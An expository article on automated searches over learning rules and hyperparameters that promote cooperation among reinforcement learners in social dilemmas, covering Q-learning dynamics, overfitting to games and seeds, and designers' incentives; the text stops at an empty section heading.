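# Searching for learning algorithms and parameters that promote cooperation, and the risk of overfitting to particular games

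## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm that cooperates?

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. When every agent pursues its own reward, the group often settles on an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached. Some researchers respond by designing a better learning algorithm by hand. Others automate this work by trying many algorithms, or many settings of one algorithm, letting agents learn with each, and keeping whichever leads to the most cooperation or the highest reward.

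The learning algorithm that such a search selects has done well in particular games, with particular co-players (the other agents in a game, whether rivals or partners), on a particular measure of success. It may be cooperative in a wider sense, or it may only suit the conditions of the search. Telling which is true requires care about what the search varies and measures.

### The games

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues,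 2026) uses the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each receives 1, which is less than the 3 each would have received if both had cooperated.

This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a somewhat broader definition. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P) and than cooperating with a defector (R > S). It must also yield more than taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S), which holds here because 6 exceeds 5. Finally, players must have a motive to defect, which can be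 greed (T > R), fear of a defecting co-player (P > S), or both. Two other well-known games meet these conditions with only one of the motives.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear: defecting pays only if the co-player defects |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed: defecting pays only if the co-player cooperates |

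Researchers also use dilemmas played on a grid, where agents move around and collect apples. In Cleanup, from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean polluted water, while those who stay behind eat the apples. In Gathering, from Leibo and colleagues, agents share a patch of apples and can use a beam to knock a rival out of play for a while. No single move in these games counts as cooperation, so Leibo and colleagues measured it in Gathering by how rarely an agent fired the beam.

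When the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Players usually value later rewards less, so a reward t rounds away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the co-player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Steady cooperation brings 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth more when γ exceeds one half.

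So patient players can sustain cooperation, but they can also sustain permanent defection, since a player gains nothing by cooperating with a co-player that always defects. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, note that most games that are at all complex have infinitely many equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad. Which one the players reach depends on how they learn, so it makes sense to search over ways of learning.

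### Strategy, learning rule and hyperparameter

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action given what has happened so far. An agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible memories, one for each combination of the two players' last actions. A strategy without randomness is then a list of four actions, one for each memory, and there are sixteen such lists. They include always defecting; tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move; and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

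The learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its strategy after experience. A hyperparameter is a number that the designer fixes before learning starts. In Q-learning, a widely used rule, the agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking a in s. After each round the agent revises the entry it has just used:

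Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much weight the newest experience gets, and γ is the discount factor, as before. A third hyperparameter, the exploration rate ε, does not appear in the formula because it controls how the agent chooses actions. With probability ε the agent acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry.

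With γ = 0.9, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 30 and lasting mutual defection 10. An agent's entry for defecting after mutual cooperation might start at 30. If the agent then defects, receives 5, and lands in a situation whose best entry is 10, the bracket comes to 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the entry falls to 28.4. With α = 0.5, it falls to 22. The learning rate can therefore determine whether one bad experience changes the agent's strategy.

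The higher table entry in each of the four situations determines a learner's strategy. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) uses this to follow two learners as they move among the 256 possible pairs of strategies. The paper classes T, R, P and S as parameters of the game, and the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor as hyperparameters of the algorithm. Including the discount factor among the hyperparameters is a little surprising, because in economics it usually describes how patient a player is, but the designer of an algorithm can adjust it like the other two.

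Many other rules adjust the strategy directly. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe a naive learner, which holds its strategy as a set of adjustable numbers φ, such as its probability of cooperating in each situation. It changes them in whichever direction most quickly raises its own expected reward V:

φ ← φ + α ∇V(φ, ψ)

The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V with respect to each number in φ, α is again a learning rate, and ψ is the co-player's current strategy. The co-player is usually updating ψ at the same time, partly in response to what this agent has been doing, but a naive learner does not account for that response because the formula treats ψ as a constant.

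### Why naive learners often end in mutual defection

The difficulty is clearest in the single-round game. Let x be one player's probability of cooperating and y the co-player's. The first player's expected reward is 3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y), and its slope with respect to x is −(1 + y). This slope is negative for every possible y, so both learners cooperate a little less after each step until they stop altogether. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) contains a more general proof that when two players, each with two actions, follow such gradients, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

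Memory ought to help, because a co-player that answers cooperation with cooperation gives the learner a reason to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how strong this reciprocity must be. In their game, a cooperator loses c and the co-player gains b. The co-player's reciprocity is its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. For each additional unit of cooperation, the learner loses c and gains b times that reciprocity, so the gradient points towards cooperation only if the reciprocity exceeds c/b.

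Wolfe and Plotkin mostly set c/b to one half, and few beginners meet the condition at that value. If a co-player's probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection are independent and uniformly random, its reciprocity has only a one in eight chance of exceeding one half. Early learning therefore tends to move towards defection. Once the learners have stopped forgiving defections, each further step towards defection also lowers their reciprocity, which makes the condition even harder to meet.

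Foerster and colleagues had pairs of naive learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, the learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the score for constant mutual defection.

Still, defection isn't inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin found that when all members of a population learn at the same rate, they all end up defecting, but when their learning rates vary, the population comes close to full cooperation, even though its members are just as selfish and short-sighted. The settings of a simple learning rule evidently affect cooperation, and the choice of rule may too. Lee and colleagues replaced the simple rule with one that a neural network computes.

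### A search on two levels

Write θ for whatever the designer may vary. It might be three numbers (α, γ and ε), the weights of a neural network that computes the updates, or the source code of a program. An outer search proposes a value of θ. Inner learning then runs: agents with that θ start afresh and play a training game against some co-player for a fixed number of rounds, changing their strategies as they go. The outer search scores the result, does the same for the other games and co-players, and takes the average:

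J(θ) = average of E[ W(g, c; θ) ] over training games g and co-players c

The search then keeps the θ with the largest J(θ). W is the score of one complete run of inner learning, and E is its expected value over random starting strategies, exploration and chance events in the game. The search estimates E by averaging several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator.

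Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, state essentially the same problem for agents that learn alone. The goal is a θ that performs well on average over a distribution of environments, but the designer normally sees only a sample of them, so the search can only compute how well θ performs on that sample.

Outer search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next θ to try. A parameter sweep works through a grid, and the number of runs grows quickly. Eimer and colleagues point out that seven hyperparameters with only three values each require 2,187 runs. Random search samples the settings. Evolutionary search copies the best candidates with small changes. Meta-learning, in the sense of learning how to learn, often adjusts θ using a gradient with respect to θ. More recently, language models have been used to rewrite the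 code of promising candidates.

When the score is taken also matters. Lee and colleagues average an agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches and weight the early ones more heavily, so a rule that reaches cooperation slowly scores lower. A score based only on the final strategies would not penalize the delay.

### Whose reward counts

The score W can be one agent's own reward, the group's total reward, or the reward of its worst-off member. In the prisoner's dilemma, one setting of the learning algorithm might lead both players to cooperate and earn 3 each, while another might lead the agent to exploit a co-player that keeps cooperating, so that the agent earns 5 and the co-player 0. If W is the agent's own reward, the exploitative setting scores higher, by 5 to 3. The cooperative setting scores higher if W is the total reward, by 6 to 5, or the worst-off player's reward, by 3 to 0.

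The two group scores agree there because 2R > T + S makes mutual cooperation best on both. In larger games, programs that do well on one score can do badly on the other. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had one language model revise the prompts and helper code that a second one used to write programs for ten agents in Cleanup. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs and the target was total reward, the group earned 3.20 per time step, but the worst-off agent finished the 1,000-step episode at −211. When the target was the worst-off agent's reward, the group earned 3.16 per time step and the worst-off agent finished at 290. The programs written for total reward assigned some agents to clean permanently, while those written for the worst-off agent's reward had agents take turns cleaning.

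Each of these figures averages only two runs, so the one per cent difference in total reward means little. The 500-point difference for the worst-off agent is far larger than the spread between runs. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, changing the target from total reward to the worst-off agent's reward cut the group's earnings from 3.12 to 2.57.

Gallego adds a caution that applies to any search that sets θ for all the players at once. A single program ran all ten agents, so no agent could shirk for its own benefit. The search found a good work schedule, but this doesn't show whether self-interested agents would keep to it. A welfare score also leaves out anyone outside the game. Meylahn and Schäfer, for example, study Q-learners as a model of competing sellers, who cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

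### Overfitting

A search overfits when the learning algorithm it selects does well on the games, partners or random seeds used for selection but worse on new ones of the same kind. The natural measure of overfitting is the gap between J(θ) in training and the same average over held-out games and partners, which the designer uses only to test the search's result. The designer can't tell how large this gap is from a high training score alone.

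Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had a language model evolve the code of a solver for card and dice games, selected the best program using four training games, and then stripped it down to its core. They measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to a perfect reply. On the training games, the stripped version was typically about six times as exploitable as the original, but on held-out games it was about a quarter less exploitable. Much of the removed code had evidently been selected because it suited the four training games. Those games are competitive and not social dilemmas, so the result bears more on automated search in general than on cooperation.

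In a social dilemma, a search can overfit to at least four things: the payoffs or rules, the co-players, the random seeds, and flaws in the score.

A change in payoffs can stop a setting from supporting cooperation, as the unforgiving co-player described earlier shows. Cooperation with it pays if γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 when T is 5. If T rises to 5.9, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the threshold rises to 0.59. A search that settled on γ = 0.55 in the first game would therefore fail to support cooperation in the second. Training on several games is the obvious protection, though a handful may not be enough. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated experiments that chose hyperparameters on two randomly selected environments out of six. The conclusions varied widely between experiments, even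 when each used 100 seeds to choose the hyperparameters.

Self-play, in which an agent meets only copies of itself, can cause a search to overfit to its co-players. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round against its copy, and so does tit-for-tat, so a search confined to self-play scores the two strategies equally. Against a steady defector, the unconditional cooperator earns 0 every round, while tit-for-tat loses only the first round and then defects too. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent that will meet strangers should return cooperation and withstand attempts to exploit it. They regard exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour in training as a core difficulty.

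Settings can overfit to the random seeds used in tuning even when the game stays the same. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) isolates this effect by tuning a solver on a single problem, so that only the seeds differ between tuning and testing. The effect can be large in reinforcement learning. Eimer and colleagues found that the settings one tuning method chose for Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed pendulum, scored about 71 on the seed used for tuning and about 341 on new seeds, where lower is better.

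A flaw in the score is harder to catch. Suppose a bug in the game hands out apples that nobody picked. A search will favour agents that trigger the bug, and if the held-out games contain it too, the training and held-out scores will agree even though neither measures what it was supposed to. Detecting the flaw takes a second measure or a look at what the agents do. Gallego looked for programs that read the simulator's internals or hard-coded their actions, and found none among the final programs from twelve runs.

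A rule that does badly in a very different kind of game has failed to transfer, which is different from overfitting. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. A rule tuned on the prisoner's dilemma may play Matching Pennies badly even if it learned the prisoner's dilemma very well. However, it can be hard to tell whether two games are of the same kind. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack, a two-player hunting game. When they reduced each game to a single choice between a cooperative and a defecting strategy, both had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the same change encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. Since a shared payoff table doesn't guarantee that two games are of the same kind, a researcher who claims overfitting has to say which range of games the training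 set represents.

### How good the best setting looks

Even when a search is run honestly and every candidate is equally good, the winner will usually look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 equally good settings and averages the reward of each over 40 runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, each average has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.079. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring setting will look, on average, about 0.079 × 3.24 ≈ 0.26 better than it is.

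In a game where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 3, that is an eighth of the difference between them, and it comes from luck alone. A rival method that truly scored 0.2 higher would appear worse if its author measured it on fresh seeds. With only 10 runs per setting, the bias grows to 0.51. Trying fewer settings helps only moderately, since the best of 10 equally good settings still looks 0.12 too good at 40 runs each. Real differences between settings, or using the same seeds for all of them, would change these figures, but some upward bias remains whenever a search reports its winning score. According to *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), most tuning methods nonetheless try settings and recommend the best one observed, as if the observations were exact.

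As a remedy, Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. In the example, 40 new runs of the winner would give an unbiased estimate, using 0.1% of the compute that the search used. The test seeds must not influence any decision. Gallego's outer search scored each revision on seeds described as held-out, but it also used those scores to decide which revisions to keep, so for the outer search they were training seeds. Luck probably accounts for only a small part of the gains in that case, because the average program improved nearly as much as the selected ones. Fresh seeds correct only for luck, so new runs in the same games against the same co-players will reproduce any overfitting to those games and co-players in full.

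## Which parameter settings make simple learners cooperate?

The designer of a Q-learner chooses its learning rate α, exploration rate ε, discount factor γ, initial Q-values, and how many past rounds it remembers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of these choices can determine whether two learners end up cooperating. The game is small enough that researchers can often work out why, which matters because a high rate of cooperation can come from reciprocity or from a mistake that both learners keep making.

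### Cooperation without memory

The simplest learner has a table with one entry for cooperating and one for defecting, so it can't respond to what its co-player did in the last round. Since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does, two such learners should end up defecting.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports simulations of pairs of simple learners playing a game in which each player has two dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally, even if one player contributed nothing. The learners had a learning rate α = 0.05, an exploration rate ε = 0.1, a discount factor γ = 0.9, and initial value estimates above the value of lasting mutual cooperation. They settled on defection when g was low, but cooperated most of the time when it was high, with short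 bursts of mutual defection.

These cycles come from out-of-date estimates. While both agents cooperate, each occasionally defects to explore and earns more than usual, so its entry for defecting rises until it passes its entry for cooperating. One agent then switches to defection, and the other soon follows because cooperating with a defector gives a low payoff. The entries for defecting then fall quickly, since the agents update them almost every round and mutual defection also gives a low payoff. The entries for cooperating barely change, because an agent that prefers to defect cooperates only when it explores. They still reflect the earlier period of mutual cooperation, so the entries for defecting soon fall below them and both agents return to cooperating. Because they return almost together, they never properly learn how badly cooperation does against a defector.

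Frequent exploration breaks the cycle by keeping both entries up to date. Banchio and Mantegazza used a continuous-time approximation to prove that the cooperative outcome exists only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). This limit is about 0.67 when g = 1.8 and 0.18 when g = 1.2. The proof assumes that both agents start with identical tables, which then stay identical. Without that assumption, the equations behave chaotically, though simulated learners still cooperate for roughly the predicted share of the time.

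Another way to make an agent learn to defect is to also update the entry for the action it did not take, using the reward that action would have earned. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same kind of exploration limit and attribute this form of cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. A parameter sweep that scored agents on cooperation would select a low exploration rate here, which reliably keeps both agents misinformed.

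### What one round of memory makes possible

An agent that remembers the last round can make its cooperation depend on what its co-player did. It has sixteen strategies to choose from, but when exploration is rare, only three can form an equilibrium in which both learners use the same strategy: always defecting, win-stay-lose-shift, and grim trigger. With one round of memory, grim trigger means cooperating only if both players cooperated in the last round.

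Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) point out in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that exploration undermines grim trigger. One exploratory defection sends both agents into defection, and they return to cooperation only if both happen to explore in the same round. Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift recover by themselves, because after a lone defection both defect once and then both cooperate again. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for these learners. Geng and colleagues show that an agent facing tit-for-tat does best to always cooperate or to always defect, depending on γ, so it has no reason to adopt tit-for-tat.

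Win-stay, lose-shift lasts only if the players are patient enough. Suppose two agents use it, have just cooperated, and never explore. An agent that keeps cooperating earns R in this round and R in the next. An agent that defects once and then returns to the strategy earns T now and P in the next round, when both defect. From the third round on, both paths bring mutual cooperation, so only the first two rounds matter:

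R + γR > T + γP, which gives γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

At equality, the agent is indifferent. The same comparison applies after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player defected, defecting is better at any discount factor, because it yields P instead of S and restores mutual cooperation one round sooner.

With payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed. A discount factor of 0.8 therefore supports win-stay, lose-shift in the first game but not in the second, though the games differ only by one point in T. A search run only on the first game would not reveal this.

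The strategy forgives after one round of punishment, so here it deters only patient players. Grim trigger, which punishes forever, needs a discount factor of only 0.5 to deter defection, even when T is 5.

Exploration raises the bar, because accidental defections make a cooperative relationship less valuable. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated by how much for payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0:

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

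With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the threshold is 0.5 without exploration, 0.60 when ε = 0.1 and 0.93 when ε = 0.3. The formula applies to Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Expected SARSA values the next situation by averaging over the actions the agent might take there, including exploratory ones, whereas Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action.

So low exploration favours cooperation with and without memory, but for different reasons. It keeps learners without memory from discovering that defection earns more, whereas for learners with memory it protects an arrangement in which defection doesn't earn more.

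### How learners get out of defection

Learners tend to keep a stable strategy once they have it. But they may never reach a cooperative one, because always defecting is stable too, whatever the discount factor. Whether learners leave defection depends partly on the initial values in their tables.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners with suitable starting values move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. They assume strict self-play, in which both players act from one shared table. In the simplest version, the agents initially prefer defection in every situation, have just defected, and never explore.

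The game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.8 can illustrate the proof. Lasting defection is worth 5 there and lasting cooperation 15. Suppose α = 0.1 and the shared table starts with these entries:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 8 | 10 |
| Both cooperated | 12 | 13 |

The agents defect, and the entry of 10 falls towards 5, the true value of permanent defection. After 26 rounds it drops below 8, and the agents start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. Alternation that begins with mutual defection is worth only 9.44, so the entry of 13 falls towards that value. Six rounds later it is below 12, and the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy win-stay,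 lose-shift. The entry of 12 then rises towards 15, and the agents keep this strategy.

The starting values have to fall within certain limits. In this example, the entry for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 5 and 9.44. The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 9.44 and 15, and must also exceed the entry for defecting after mutual defection. If the entry for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 4 instead of 8, the entry for defecting after mutual defection would have levelled off at 5 and the agents would have defected forever.

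Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore a little, provided that α and ε are small enough. The extended theorem does not guarantee steady cooperation, because the agents learn, with high probability, either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift, and a pair that plays lose-shift cooperates only every other round. In simulations with γ = 0.6, cooperation was most likely when α and ε were small. No run led to cooperation at the highest exploration rate, at which agents took the action they considered worse in a fifth of all rounds. Agents that used a neural network instead of the table also learned win-stay, lose-shift, after first training against a random player.

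Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation. When two agents share one table of values, the same action has the highest value for both after a round in which they acted alike, so only exploration can make one of them defect alone. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave each learner its own table, though both had the same settings. Learners still cooperated less when every entry started at the value of lasting defection than when it started at the value of lasting cooperation, but the games and discount factors at which cooperation began to appear were much the same.

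### Why noisy learning can help

Learners with separate tables and random starting values can also reach cooperation, and errors in their estimates help them do so. Barfuss and Meylahn showed this by first removing the errors. They changed each table entry by exactly its expected amount, so chance affected only the starting values. With γ = 0.99, the agents reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40 to 50% of starting points, and only if α and ε were both below about 0.1. With full-sized steps, where each agent jumped straight to the best reply to its co-player's current strategy, at most 1.6% of the possible pairs of strategies led to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs and other settings.

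Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced noise into the learning process. Each agent kept its strategy fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, then updated its table from what it had experienced. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, more than 80% of 1,000 runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the share without noise. They tentatively suggest that errors occasionally push agents out of any equilibrium, but less often out of this one than the others, so runs gradually collect there.

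Geng and colleagues' analysis of a simpler game, the single-round Stag Hunt, supports this explanation. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in this game. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so agents that learn from small batches switch between equilibria more often. When exploration is rare, agents spend more time cooperating than defecting if R − T > P − S, meaning a player loses more by abandoning mutual cooperation than by abandoning mutual defection.

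Lowering the learning rate therefore makes noise-free learners more likely to find cooperation, but it also weakens the noise that helps learners escape defection. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, raising the learning rate α made learning faster but sometimes lowered the final level of cooperation. An exploration rate of ε = 0.3 produced little cooperation, while very low rates made learning slow. Learning time is a practical concern, since learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and learners that used batches needed about 100,000.

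### A boundary for learners that never settle

If agents keep exploring and learning at a constant rate, noise keeps moving them from one strategy to another, so they don't settle on one. In their July 2026 study, Meylahn and Schäfer therefore ask what share of the time two such learners spend in cooperative pairs of strategies. Each learner has its own table and remembers one round, and both use the same constant values of α, ε and γ.

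Meylahn and Schäfer use the gaps between table entries to predict which equilibrium agents will spend more time in. At each equilibrium, they calculate how far the entry for the better action exceeds the entry for the worse one in each of the four situations. The equilibrium is weakest where this gap is smallest, because a run of misleading experience can most easily reverse an agent's preference there. They expect agents to spend more time in win-stay, lose-shift than in constant defection if its smallest gap is larger than constant defection's.

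Without exploration, the gap under constant defection is P − S in every situation. The smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is (R − T) + γ(R − P), which is the quantity that had to be positive for the strategy to be stable. Now it has to exceed P − S:

γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P)

This is Geng and colleagues' condition for the Stag Hunt with γ(R − P) added, the future loss that memory lets a co-player inflict. With exploration, the boundary becomes

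γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

The noise-free thresholds for three prisoner's dilemmas show a wide gap between a strategy that can last and one that dominates. A threshold of 1 or more cannot be reached.

| T, R, P, S | γ for stable grim trigger | γ for stable win-stay, lose-shift | γ for win-stay, lose-shift to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
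| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10, 8, 1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

In the second game with γ = 0.8, the smallest gap is 0.6 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1 under constant defection. The boundary therefore predicts that learners who keep exploring will mostly defect, although the shared-table agents above settled permanently into cooperation in the same game at the same discount factor. In the third game, the boundary is easily reached, though exploration raises it to 0.54 when ε = 0.1 and to 0.71 when ε = 0.2.

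Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. They ran each combination from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds, with α and ε between 0.1 and 0.2 and γ between 0.55 and 0.85. They tracked the three equilibria and two other strategy pairs that had appeared often in preliminary simulations. Together these five pairs took up 77 to 90% of the time on average, depending on α and ε. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. A combination counted as cooperative if more than half of the tracked time went to pairs that always cooperated, played win-stay lose-shift, or played what Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift.

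They graded the predictions with the macro F1 score. For each of the two outcomes, F1 combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that the rule identified, and the macro score averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, which is impressive for a formula with no number fitted to the simulations. Schaefer's earlier boundary includes a correction for the learning rate that Schaefer estimated from the simulated data, so its good fit to those data is weaker evidence.

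Both boundaries depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, but the noise-free stability threshold for win-stay, lose-shift does not. A designer who checked only that threshold would miss the effect of S, which helps determine how hard it is for the learners to stop defecting.

The boundary predicts where mutual defection ends better than where mutual cooperation begins. In Meylahn and Schäfer's tests, it scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both agents defected in at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both cooperated in at least half. On the cooperative side of the boundary, especially near it, one agent cooperates while the other defects in many rounds, though the agents take each role about equally often.

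The boundary also can't predict how long learning will take, since it leaves out the learning rate. When α and ε were both 0.025, the starting tables still mattered after 200 million rounds, and the score fell to 0.82. Meylahn and Schäfer left out discount factors above 0.85 for similar reasons, so their test doesn't cover the value of 0.99 that Barfuss and Meylahn used. The derivation is also heuristic, since it compares the gaps but ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations. It relies on the conjecture that the long-run shares of time don't depend on where the learners start, which the simulations support.

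### Reciprocity or a lucky stop

In many simulations, especially of competing sellers, agents explore less and less until they almost stop learning. The economists Abada and Lambin, whose criticism prompted Meylahn and Schäfer to keep exploration constant, think this decline is a key cause of the cooperation seen in such simulations. If exploration ends while both agents happen to be cooperating, neither tries defecting again, and they keep cooperating whether or not either would have punished the other for defecting.

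Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, provide evidence for this suspicion. They trained two Q-learners to set prices, with exploration that decreased over time. When they then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other also cut its price, and both gradually returned to their old prices, which resembles punishment followed by forgiveness. But when they forced the first agent to raise its price, the other still cut its own, even though there was no undercutting to punish. The agents may simply have learned to return to familiar prices after any disturbance.

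Grondin and colleagues also report that Q-learners with fading exploration cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 and γ = 0.95. For these payoffs, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is exactly 1, so that strategy can't have been stable. Agents with one round of memory could have sustained cooperation through grim trigger once exploration had faded, or learning could have stopped while they happened to be cooperating. Their average rewards would look the same in both cases.

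Results from models with constant exploration address part of the objection, because they can't be explained by exploration stopping at a lucky moment. In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, each agent took the action it considered worse in at least 5% of rounds, for 200 million rounds, so it kept receiving new evidence about defection. Agents still used cooperative strategies for most of the tracked time in large parts of the parameter range. Barfuss and Meylahn also kept exploration constant.

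However, learners that explore at a constant rate can cooperate without reciprocity. Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless learners did so because their estimates stayed wrong. An agent that judged defection correctly would gain from it against a memoryless co-player, but not against win-stay, lose-shift with γ above the threshold. There, a defector gains T − R once and then loses more than that, in discounted terms, in the round of mutual defection that follows. This is reciprocity in a real if limited sense, although it doesn't establish how the strategy would fare against a partner that learned in some other way.

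All of these models, including those in the reply, give both learners the same settings. In their pricing game, Grondin and colleagues instead let one agent's exploration fade at a different rate from the other's. The agent that explored for longer earned more, because it could still adapt to exploit its rival's behaviour after the rival had settled. Even if certain settings lead to cooperation when both designers adopt them, each designer may therefore have a reason to choose different ones.

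## Would rival designers choose the cooperative settings?

A researcher running a search can choose the settings of both agents, but each of two competing companies controls only its own agent's settings. The companies play the designers' game, in which each designer chooses an algorithm or its settings, the algorithms play each other for many rounds, and each designer receives what its own algorithm earned. Papers often call this a meta-game.

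A pair of settings is a Nash equilibrium of this game if neither designer can earn more by changing only their own settings. A pair lies on the Pareto front if no other pair would give one designer more without giving the other less. A search that maximises total reward finds a pair on the Pareto front, but rivals have no reason to keep to that pair unless it is also an equilibrium.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, simulated a market with two sellers in which each earns 0.22 a round at competitive prices and 0.34 if they jointly charge the monopoly price. Two of the options open to a designer were a Q-learner that starts with random table entries and one whose table comes from earlier training, in which it learned to keep prices high with a partner. The learning rate was 0.5 in both cases. The sellers' average profits over 10,000 rounds were:

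| | Designer 2: random table | Designer 2: trained table |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: random table** | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.31 |
| **Designer 1: trained table** | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Both designers earn more with two random tables than with two trained ones. But each designer does better with a trained table whichever table its rival uses. If the rival uses a random table, for example, switching from a random table to a trained one raises a designer's profit from 0.29 to 0.31. If these were the only options, the choice of table would itself be a prisoner's dilemma, and the pair of random tables would not be stable.

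### Choosing how fast to learn

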